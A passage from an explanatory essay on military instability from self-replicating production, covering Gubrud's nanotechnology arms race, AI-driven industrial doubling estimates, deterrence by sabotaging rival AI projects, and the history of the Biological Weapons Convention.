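The ratio stays at 16 to 1 for most of the build-up, but 16 kilograms of machinery against one kilogram is not enough to win a war. The lead is most useful at about seven and a half hours, when the leader has a million tonnes more than its rival, and it is gone an hour later. If the leader expects the rival to be hostile, it has one hour in which it would lose least by attacking, and it gives up its advantage if it waits. In Ellsberg's formula, the leader would now lose less by striking first and more from continued peace, and both changes lower the threshold for an attack.

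The rival can make the same calculation. It has the most reason to attack before the leader reaches the ceiling, with whatever weapons it already has. Gubrud gave the example of an established superpower that sees a newcomer building faster and attacks while its own older arsenal is still effective.

If the two states control different amounts of land and energy, the side with more has a higher limit on its growth and keeps an advantage after both have stopped growing. Gubrud therefore expected the race to continue as a contest for more material, especially in the oceans and in space, which no state owns.

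The table makes the build-up look faster than it would be, because it leaves out the time needed to turn replicators into weapons and assumes that energy arrives as fast as the machines can use it. If each kilogram took 100 megajoules to make, somewhere between the figures for new steel and new aluminium today, the final doubling would use energy at about three times the rate the whole world does now. The replicators would have to build power plants or solar collectors at the same pace. Otherwise, growth would become linear once energy ran short, and an hour's delay would matter less and less. Gubrud's day-long build-up is best read as an outer limit for a mature technology. He expected early systems to be slower, use more energy and need special facilities such as vats of fluid.

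### Forces within reach of each other

A rapid arms race need not end in war if each side can absorb a first strike. On crisis stability, Gubrud argues that replicated forces often could not absorb one, because the opposing sides' forces would be mixed together.

In the oceans and in near-Earth orbit, no border keeps opposing forces apart. Each side would fill these spaces with small sensors and weapons, partly to watch those of the other side. As their numbers grew, the distance between neighbouring enemy devices would shrink, and so would the time a weapon needed to hit its target. A thousandfold increase in numbers cuts the average distance to a tenth.

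Suppose one side sends all its devices an encrypted order to fire at the same instant shortly afterwards, each at the nearest opponent. The victim may have programmed its own devices to counterattack as soon as any of them detects an ambush. But a warning cannot travel faster than light, and since the attack begins everywhere at once, a warning from a distant device arrives too late to help. It would arrive even later under water, where radio hardly carries and sound travels only about 1.5 kilometres a second. Two equal forces could coexist until one fired, and the side that fired first might keep most of its force while the other lost nearly everything.

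Gubrud argued that the same devices would expose the submarines on which second-strike capability has depended since the 1960s, because nothing as large as a Trident missile submarine could hide wherever an enemy could spread enough tiny sensors. As a rough illustration, a million tonnes of material would make a trillion one-gram devices. If a state spread them evenly through the oceans' 1.3 billion or so cubic kilometres of water, they would be about 110 metres apart, which is less than the 170-metre length of a Trident submarine. Nobody knows whether a one-gram machine could power itself for months, recognise a submarine and report it through sea water, or how many such machines the submarine's owner could destroy.

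Gubrud thought the danger was greatest in space, where weapons might strike at or near the speed of light. On land, borders would keep the two sides' forces apart, so strike times would become very short but would not approach zero. Settlements far out in the solar system might eventually be beyond the reach of a first strike, but he expected disputes over who owned that territory to come much earlier.

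This part of the argument depends on choices that states could make differently. They might, for example, agree to keep their devices out of certain waters or orbits, as navies sometimes agree to keep their ships apart. Gubrud assumed unrestrained deployment because he thought a state would soon build nearly as much as it cheaply could.

### Why nuclear weapons complicate the argument

Gubrud accepted that having sixteen times as many conventional weapons as a rival would not disarm it if it still had nuclear missiles. He expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was very refined, and doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal even then.

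He did describe ways in which nanotechnology might weaken that deterrent. Replicating machines could dig shelters for a whole population within days and produce missile interceptors in almost any number. Insect-sized devices could slip into a rival's territory and disable its older weapons at a set moment. Like the missile defences of the Cold War, the shelters and interceptors would be most useful to a state that struck first.

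But the threatened state could respond by building more warheads and hiding them better. Gubrud estimated that the world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives between 1945 and 1997. He thought a country with the resources of the United States could make hundreds of thousands with existing methods, and imagined arsenals in the millions if replicating machines built them. Some might be designed to spread radiation, which would be especially damaging to tiny machinery. Gubrud therefore thought a nanotechnology arms race might end with far larger nuclear arsenals and a new balance of terror, which might still be unstable.

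He also thought it implausible that any state would gain a large one-sided lead, because research was going on in many countries and reaching the goal a few years early would cost far more than reaching it alongside everyone else. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the fifteen-minute doubling time. A state six months ahead in research could reach its resource ceiling in a day, nearly six months before its rival made a first replicator. Unless the first replicators were slow, a modest research lead would therefore produce an overwhelming lead in production. During those months, the main restraint on the leader would be the rival's existing nuclear weapons.

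Gubrud's conclusion that deterrence would become obsolete is therefore stronger than his argument supports. He wrote that large nuclear arsenals ought to deter any adventure likely to bring on their use. He feared that a commander might expect to fight only in the oceans or in space, without touching either side's homeland or provoking a nuclear reply. A war could plausibly begin this way, but it would require a misjudgement as well as a new technology.

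In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018), Umbrello and Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute were more hopeful. They pointed out that only ten of about 200 countries had ever built nuclear weapons and only two had run an open-ended nuclear arms race. They argued that most states want precise weapons with limited destructive power, and that the United States and Russia might be more willing to give up nuclear weapons if molecular manufacturing made these precise, limited weapons cheap. They worried more about terrorists and rogue states, but tentatively expected the overall military effect to be beneficial.

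Historically, states have often declined to enter arms races. But nuclear weapons never multiplied in minutes, so that history is a poor guide to how governments would behave if an hour's delay could be decisive. Cheap precision weapons could also make matters worse, because one accurate enough to replace a nuclear warhead may be accurate enough to destroy an enemy's missiles. Whether such weapons encouraged disarmament would depend on whether nuclear forces could survive an attack by them.

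### Gray goo

Public debate about nanotechnology has mostly concerned a different danger, "gray goo", the popular name for replicators that escape into the environment and turn living things into copies of themselves. Drexler raised the possibility in 1986, warning that tough artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Gray goo would be a self-replicating weapon, as the term is used here, if someone released it deliberately, whereas Gubrud's arms race requires only self-replicating production.

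Gubrud saw little military value in such weapons. He thought it possible to make an artificial germ that replicates freely and kills people with certain DNA, but judged that it would endanger its makers and probably be easy to defend against. It would also be useless against an enemy whose automated forces did not depend on people. He described war as a contest in which each side tries to suppress the other's capabilities first, and a slow plague would leave the enemy's weapons working.

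*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes an analysis by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology that explains why gray goo would be hard to make. Each tiny machine would have to move through the environment, protect itself with a shell, carry complete blueprints and computers to read them, break down whatever chemicals it found, and build new machines from the results. A factory needs none of the equipment for foraging. The Center saw essentially no military or commercial value in gray goo and only limited value for terrorists, though it thought someone might use the threat for blackmail. It ruled out an accidental release from molecular manufacturing, but not deliberate construction, which nothing in physics seems to forbid.

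In 2004 Chris Phoenix, the Center's other co-founder, and Drexler argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that useful molecular manufacturing needs no free-roaming replicators. Small fabricators could be fixed in place inside a factory, like the parts of a printer. Because they would depend on the factory for power, materials and instructions, they would stop working if removed. The factory could make the parts for another factory, so output could still grow exponentially. Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

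In a passage quoted by Freitas and Merkle, the paper argues that weapons would be easier to build than grey goo and more likely to attract funding, so the dangers should be discussed in the context of arms control. In a newspaper article the same month, *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), Drexler complained that talk of runaway replicators had diverted attention from serious issues, including strategic competition. Some readers nonetheless took the paper as a retreat from his view that the technology was dangerous.

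Gubrud's arms race is therefore still possible in principle with fixed factories, though it may be slower. Treder expected a portable factory to produce its own weight in goods every day. If all of that output went into more factories, their number would double about once a day, and the 30 doublings in the table would take a month instead of seven and a half hours. A rival would have time to notice the buildup and would know which sites to inspect or bomb.

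### Could anyone build an assembler?

Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, became the best-known sceptic. He argued in 2001 that a chemical reaction involves the atom being moved and perhaps a dozen of its neighbours. A machine would need an arm to control each of them, and arms made of atoms would be too thick to fit into so small a space. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, where the atom bonds to the arm and cannot be released.

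Drexler replied that assemblers would not need such fingers. Ribosomes, which make proteins in living cells, already build complex molecules by following coded instructions, and he argued that an assembler would similarly bring reactive molecules together in the right position to react. In their published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that biological machinery works in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon. Ribosomes prove that programmable molecular machines can exist, but they do not prove that dry, rigid machines can copy themselves in fifteen minutes.

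The US National Research Council concluded in its 2006 review, *A Matter of Size*, that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might eventually be. *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* (Kosal 2014), a study for a US defence programme, noted that the idea of nanotechnology weapons that would alter the geopolitical landscape "remains to be realized". The nanotechnology that had reached the market consisted of products such as sunscreens, coatings and stronger materials.

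Experiments have since added evidence to the dispute. In May 2026 CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company whose team includes Freitas and Merkle, reported that it had built small carbon structures by mechanical force. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They fix specially designed molecules upright on a silicon surface, each carrying a pair of carbon atoms at its tip. They then lower a flat silicon chip onto one of these molecules until the carbon bonds to a prepared spot on the chip. When they pull the chip away, the molecule's bond to the carbon breaks and the pair stays on the chip.

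At least for this reaction, the method avoids both of Smalley's problems. The carbon is part of the tool from the start, so nothing has to pick it up, and the tool releases it because the carbon's bond to the tool breaks before its bond to the structure being built. The team placed single pairs correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent, and success rates for more complicated steps ranged from 84 to 97 per cent. It also added second pairs on top of the first to make four-atom chains. The largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms.

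The company can also remove atoms. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that left carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts on bare silicon and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. After the researchers replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, it removed silicon in all 163 recorded attempts. They used this new version to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

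These results show that mechanical force can direct some chemical reactions with atomic precision, but they are still very far from a replicator. The equipment operates in an extreme vacuum, mostly at four degrees above absolute zero, and makes none of its own parts. Each molecule delivers its carbon once, and the operators then move on to a fresh one. Errors would also accumulate in a larger structure, and Drexler's assembler has a billion atoms. If every step succeeded 97 per cent of the time and no one could repair mistakes, the chance of completing just 100 steps without an error would be about 5 per cent.

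Automation helps, but existing machines are still slow. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, researchers let an AI system run a microscope that pushes molecules across a copper surface. According to Techno-Science's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (2026), the system arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb using about 900 moves over more than 25 hours, and a person had to restore the microscope's tip from time to time. Each move takes about a minute. At that rate, placing a billion atoms one at a time would take about 1,900 years.

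Building many structures in parallel would be faster. In DNA origami, researchers design strands of DNA that fold themselves into a planned shape, and a single batch can yield a trillion copies. Yet *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) reports that stability, scale and manufacturing still limit the method. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) surveyed the wider field and also found scaling up to be a huge barrier. It criticised writers on the subject for concentrating on extreme visions and neglecting the intermediate technologies that laboratories were developing.

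So Gubrud's fifteen-minute replication time remains an assumption, in effect taken from bacteria. His reasoning does not depend on molecular machinery, however. He observed that any fully automated production system is potentially self-replicating, though he expected one made of ordinary machines to copy itself much more slowly.

### Monitoring the mass production of arms

Gubrud thought an outright ban on using assemblers to make weapons could easily be dismissed as impractical and impossible to verify. He proposed monitoring for large build-ups, whose most threatening feature would be the sheer mass of weapons. States could promise not to produce arms on that scale or prepare the facilities to do so, and each would let its treaty partners keep agreed monitoring equipment on its territory. The equipment would only have to show that no large build-up was under way, without finding every hidden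 assembler.

He also wanted a general treaty against placing or testing destructive devices in orbit and against aiming ground-based weapons at objects in space. Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, reached a similar view on space weapons but treated the universal assembler as a visionary idea. Altmann recommended banning scattered sensors smaller than several centimetres and, with very few exceptions, mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres. These bans would apply directly to the intermingled forces that worried Gubrud. By contrast, the ban on free-roaming replicators that Phoenix and Drexler wanted would not stop states from multiplying fixed factories.

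How well monitoring could work also depends on the doubling time. If factories double once a month, a state that starts cheating just after a weekly inspection will have grown its stock by only about 18 per cent by the next one. If they double every fifteen minutes, weekly inspections are useless, and even a permanent sensor gives little protection unless the other side can respond within minutes. Early machines that needed large vats or unusual materials would be easier to monitor than mature ones.

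Gubrud doubted that any such arrangement would survive a serious confrontation, because a state that felt threatened could withdraw. He saw no safe alternative to an integrated international security system, in effect a single global regime. He thought states should at least set up the monitoring while they were at peace, but saw that this would be politically difficult. He argued that arms control has no natural supporters except a public afraid of war, and that people are least afraid when agreement would be easiest.

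## Robot factories that build robot factories

Ordinary machines could also multiply if machines did every job in making them, from mining the ore to wiring the control panels. A network of mines, power stations and factories replicates itself if its machines can together make more of every machine in the network, even if no single robot can build a whole robot. The owner could switch the network to making drones or missiles at any point.

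People still do much of this work because they can see what is in front of them and decide what to do. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for half a century, but engineers have had to program each movement in advance. Some researchers expect AI to remove that limit, and they have tried to calculate how fast such a network could grow.

### Estimates of the doubling time

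Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make two rough estimates in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Both estimates assume today's physical technology and cheap, plentiful AI labour. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the manual work.

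The first estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers owned about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and added about $2.6 trillion of value, so they would take about two years to double their capital. Davidson and Hadshar thought better management by AI might make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

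The second estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also have to build new factories, and building them quickly is expensive, which raises the payback time to between one and two years. Cheaper AI labour brings it back down to about one year.

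Davidson and Hadshar had limited confidence in these numbers, and their appendix ends by suggesting "a few years" instead. Both methods depend on today's prices, which would change drastically in an economy that no longer needed human workers. The first method also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, included these suppliers by using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. American military planners began using such tables after 1945 to study how fast industry could prepare for a war with the Soviet Union.

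Suppose an industry needs 80 cents' worth of buildings and equipment to produce a dollar's worth of goods a year. Of that dollar, 40 cents pays for materials and power and 10 cents replaces worn-out equipment, leaving 50 cents for expansion. If all of it goes into new equipment, the stock grows at a rate of 50/80, or about 62 per cent a year, and doubles in about 13 months. Binder made this calculation for some 400 industries at once and looked for the mix of industries that could grow fastest together. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and extra factories would have no workers.

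Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds the complications one at a time. The table converts its growth rates into doubling times.

| What the estimate includes | Round-the-clock work with normal stoppages | Every machine running every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computers replace all workers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy also become more expensive | 12 months | 7 months |
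| New plant also takes time to build | 14 months | 9 months |
| People also consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumed, the doubling time in the first row rises only from 11 months to 18. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder let producers choose among existing methods instead of copying current practice, and the doubling time fell to between four and eight months.

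These figures describe an economy already arranged for growth. Today's economy makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods for this, and Binder expects the shift to take several years. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

The most contested assumption is that machines can do all the work. Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI systems were not close to doing so, and that his own attempts to automate his job had failed. But he argued that a few tasks machines could not do would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This holds only if the freed workers can learn the remaining task.

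The calculation also leaves out foreign trade, a serious omission for a country that might be arming against its own suppliers. And a table of 400 industries can hide a shortage of one specialized machine. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* had expected advanced chip production to be the main bottleneck, but still thought fast growth likely. Binder's figures suggest that nothing about ordinary steel, machinery and building production rules out yearly doubling, but they can't show that anyone will automate all of it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 economic indicators, found no decisive evidence of such a transformation as of July 2026.

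### What drone production shows

Drones are the obvious place to look for an early version of such a build-up. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025 and that production was doubling every 33 months. Output of the small drones that both sides in Ukraine fly by video link rose above two million a year. Much of this production began in workshops without a factory line.

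Weapons production can grow quickly without large, purpose-built plants. This makes arms control harder, because inspectors and satellites find a few big factories more easily than thousands of workshops. Denain and Rivière thought that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030, with human engineers and workers still in charge.

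But this growth is almost no evidence about self-replication, because drones don't build drones. Producers expanded by hiring people, opening workshops and buying more motors, chips and propellers from suppliers. Denain and Rivière set aside robots building robots. The machines in their survey that do help make other machines are industrial robot arms, whose production has been doubling only about every eight years.

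According to their historical figures, American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. That is faster than in most of Binder's estimates. The United States did this by converting car factories and moving workers from other jobs, but a country eventually runs out of factories to convert and workers to move. A self-replicating economy could keep doubling for longer because it would make its own workers.

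### A lead measured in doublings

Gubrud's formula for the force ratio, 2^(lead / doubling time), also applies to these factories. If industry doubles once a year, a three-month lead is a quarter of a doubling and gives a force ratio of 2^0.25, or about 1.2. If industry doubles every week, the same lead is 13 doublings and gives a ratio of 2¹³, or 8,192.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a three-month lead | Lead needed for 16 to 1 |
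|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.09 to 1 | 8 years |
| 1 year | 1.19 to 1 | 4 years |
| 6 months | 1.41 to 1 | 2 years |
| 1 month | 8 to 1 | 4 months |
| 1 week | 8,192 to 1 | 4 weeks |

The instability therefore depends on how many doubling times the leader is ahead, not on replication itself. If factories took a year to copy themselves, a three-month head start would matter less than many ordinary advantages. For example, if the rival started later but with twice as much industry, the leader would need a full year's head start just to draw level.

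Longer leads still matter. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times its rival's production. A country can also fall behind by consuming more of its output. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two equal countries could each grow at 80 per cent a year by reinvesting everything, but one consumes half its output. After two years, the other has about twice its production. Each government would therefore feel some pressure to keep its citizens' consumption low, which is arms-race instability even if neither side fears a surprise attack.

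Doubling times might also shrink. Producers usually find cheaper methods as they gain experience, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it doubles after every three, the middle value, and the population initially doubles yearly, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months and the next three take nine. A rival that stays three months behind on the same path is at first outproduced by 1.2 to 1. The ratio reaches 4 to 1 by the leader's twelfth doubling, a little over five and a half years after the start, and 11 to 1 about ten weeks later.

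The fastest doubling time such factories could eventually reach is much less certain than their initial one. Davidson and Hadshar suggest an eventual limit of days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling. But animals eat energy that plants have already captured, while an industrial system has to build its own energy supply. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that solar-powered factories could not double as fast as the note supposed. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. A solar panel today takes very roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it. That time would have to fall to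 about ten days for a solar-powered system to double every week.

### A build-up that takes years

Slow doubling gives a rival time to notice the buildup. A country doubling its industry every year would have to open mines, build power stations and cover large areas with factories, all of which satellites can see. Governments could exchange data, invite inspectors and bargain over limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over missile silos.

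Governments would find it harder to bargain over robot factories than over missile silos, because a silo has only one use, while the same robots could make tractors one month and drones the next. A government that counted a rival's weapons would learn little about how many the rival could have in a year, and limiting automated factories would also limit national wealth. Binder doubts that governments could stop growth driven by these factories for long, since any country that allowed it would soon be much richer than those that did not.

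The same years of warning also give a rival time to attack, and the danger is greatest early on, while the build-up is visible and still easy to stop. Suppose, in Ellsberg's formula, that a state counts being struck first as a loss of 100 and its neighbour's future dominance as a loss of 40. Attacking now would mean a loss of only 20, because the neighbour's new factories have yet to produce many weapons, so the state already has a preventive motive. If it waits until the neighbour has armed and the loss from attacking has risen to 80, it should strike first only if it is at least about 67 per cent sure that the neighbour will attack.

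The growing state could promise not to use its future strength, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it was strong. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers preventive war most plausible where a state cannot make such a promise credible. "AGI" in the title stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all cognitive work at least as well as the most competent people.

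The temptation has precedents. In the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to expect restraint again. Leaders may dismiss the threat as science fiction, an attack might not work, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and might risk it again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

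A state that feared its rival's robot factories could act before they were built by attacking the data centres that train the AI. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master cognitive work before physical work, so the data centres would come first. They would also be fewer and easier to hit than an industry spread across a continent.

### Deterrence by sabotage

One prominent proposal would use this vulnerability to restrain states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let another build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, without trying to stop it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect a rival to feel threatened whether the project succeeds or its makers lose control of it.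 Each state should therefore expect others to sabotage any bid for dominance, and so should not attempt one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses that starts with spying. The next step is covert attacks that spoil a training run or make chips fail more often, followed by open cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them. The last two steps are physical strikes and then threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, since training runs often go wrong anyway and sabotage could be mistaken for an ordinary fault. Burying a data centre for protection would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

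They claim that this situation already exists but needs care to remain stable. In their view, states should tell each other what they would do at each step, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary online service. States should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the ABM Treaty left both superpowers open to retaliation.

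For nuclear deterrence, Schelling wanted each side's retaliatory weapons to be safe so that neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM needs each side's AI projects to be exposed so that the other can strike them first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, objects that this reverses the logic that kept the Cold War from becoming an open war. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that MAIM relies on attacking early rather than on retaliation, but argue that it can be useful without meeting the standards of nuclear deterrence.

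### Red lines, visibility and escalation

AI improves gradually, with no single event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country could keep adding computing power in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as one line that states should not cross. They add that vague threats can work too, since the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. The example is less reassuring for AI, because a country would find it harder to stop improving software its economy depends on than to refrain from blacking out the American power grid.

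Even a clear line is of little use if nobody can tell who has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are poor measures of AI progress, since a better algorithm can make up for a shortage of both. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model developed for much less money than its American competitors had spent. A government could miss such a breakthrough, or mistake a large order of chips for one and attack a harmless project. If each side knew the other might make this mistake, both would have a reason to attack first, as in Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar.

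Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would create these fears, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce them. They are right about the first point. But under MAIM, governments would also prepare attacks and leave their own projects open to attack, which makes acting on a false alarm easier.

Nobody knows how far a government would go in response. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) asks whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets if an army relied on their systems, which is unsettled. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so is not credible. Mazarr also quotes the earlier warning in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that the result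 could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Delaney roughly estimated a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show that the outcome depends on several uncertain steps. The last step matters most for stability, because if China attacks and the United States does not back down, the two countries are in an escalating conflict.

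RAND analysts favour making sabotage less rewarding. Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they disperse and protect their data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry, and proposes making the AI industry more resilient. Protection makes a project a poor target for a first strike and gives its owner less reason to panic at a false alarm, but it doesn't reassure a rival that is falling behind. Mazarr expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly enough to limit that rival's fear, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to open a decisive gap within months or years, a disagreement that is largely about the doubling time.

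## Germ weapons and computer worms

A self-replicating weapon multiplies after its owner releases it, whereas a robot factory multiplies on its owner's land and people can still decide when to use the weapons it makes. States have built two kinds of self-replicating weapon, contagious germs and computer worms, and both have a long enough history to test whether replication helps one country disarm another.

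### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

The United States began making germ weapons during the Second World War and stopped in 1969. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an immediate review of the programme that year, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of declassified papers. After the review, President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November that the country would give up all biological weapons, including those meant only to make people ill, and would limit its biological research to defence, such as work on immunisation. He promised only that the United States would not use chemical weapons first.

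Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, justified the stricter rule for germs by their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which might include global epidemics. This describes smallpox well, since it spreads from person to person. But Nixon's main public argument was weakest for the weapons he was giving up, because the American arsenal consisted mostly of agents that rarely or never spread this way. People infected by inhaling anthrax, for example, hardly ever infect anyone else. The bacteria multiply inside each victim, but the number of victims depends on how much the attacker releases and where the wind carries it, much as with poison gas. American planners preferred such agents partly because they could estimate whom an attack would harm.

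Other reasons probably mattered more. Germ weapons depended on the weather and took days to work, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter anyone who might use germs against it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that germ weapons were also cheap, so American research would mainly show poorer countries how to get a weapon of mass destruction. The United States, with thousands of nuclear warheads, had little to gain from that. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying privately that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. If so, giving up germ weapons barely weakened American deterrence.

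### A ban without inspectors

Nixon also backed a British draft treaty that until then only Canada had supported. The draft became the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members, now nearly 190 countries, promise not to make or keep germs and toxins except in the kinds and amounts that peaceful work requires, and not to build weapons for spreading them. Work on vaccines and other defences remains legal.

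The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto an investigation. In 1972 the Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors in, and American officials thought germ weapons had so little military value that a few cheats would not matter much.

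The missile agreements of the same year also did without inspectors, because each side could count the other's silos by satellite. Satellites are little help with germs, because a tank that grows bacteria for a weapon looks like one that grows bacteria for a vaccine, and a single ordinary building can hold it. Limits on numbers work for missiles because a country has to build each one, but a small sample of germs can be grown into a new stockpile, so even a perfect count of stocks would be of little use.

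From 1995 to 2001 negotiators tried to add a system of declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. Verification is now one of seven topics before a working group of the convention's members. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after its August session the group had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a review conference in 2027. The delegates had moved closer to agreement on a mechanism for reviewing new science, but disagreed sharply over restrictions on transferring biological materials and equipment.

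The Soviet Union had meanwhile shown that a government could secretly break a treaty when nobody checked compliance. It was one of the three governments that took formal custody of the convention, yet it began enlarging its germ weapons programme at about the time it signed. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

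In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and for years some Western scientists, including Meselson, found this plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson and his colleagues then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

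Western governments learned the scale of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, reached Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's former deputy head, reached the United States in 1992. Alibek described preparations to use smallpox and plague as well as anthrax. By his account, the contagious agents were for distant targets such as American cities, where an epidemic would be less likely to spread back to Soviet territory. Outside researchers have found few documents that show when or how commanders would have used these agents.

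Alibek also wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick. The United States had no way to prove it had stopped, so Soviet scientists kept competing with a programme that no longer existed. For its part, the US State Department has formally assessed since 2021 that Russia has an offensive germ weapons programme, which Russia denies.

### Why contagion makes a poor first strike

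To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to destroy its missiles, bombers and submarines before they can be used. A long-range missile arrives in about half an hour, while a contagious disease takes days to cause its first symptoms and weeks to spread.

Suppose an attacker infects 1,000 people with an imaginary disease, each patient infects three others, and each round of infection takes two weeks. There would be 3,000 new cases after two weeks, 9,000 after four and 27,000 after six. New cases would double about every nine days, which is fast for an epidemic but far too slow for a first strike. The victim's government would have weeks to close its borders, put its nuclear forces on alert and try to find out who was responsible.

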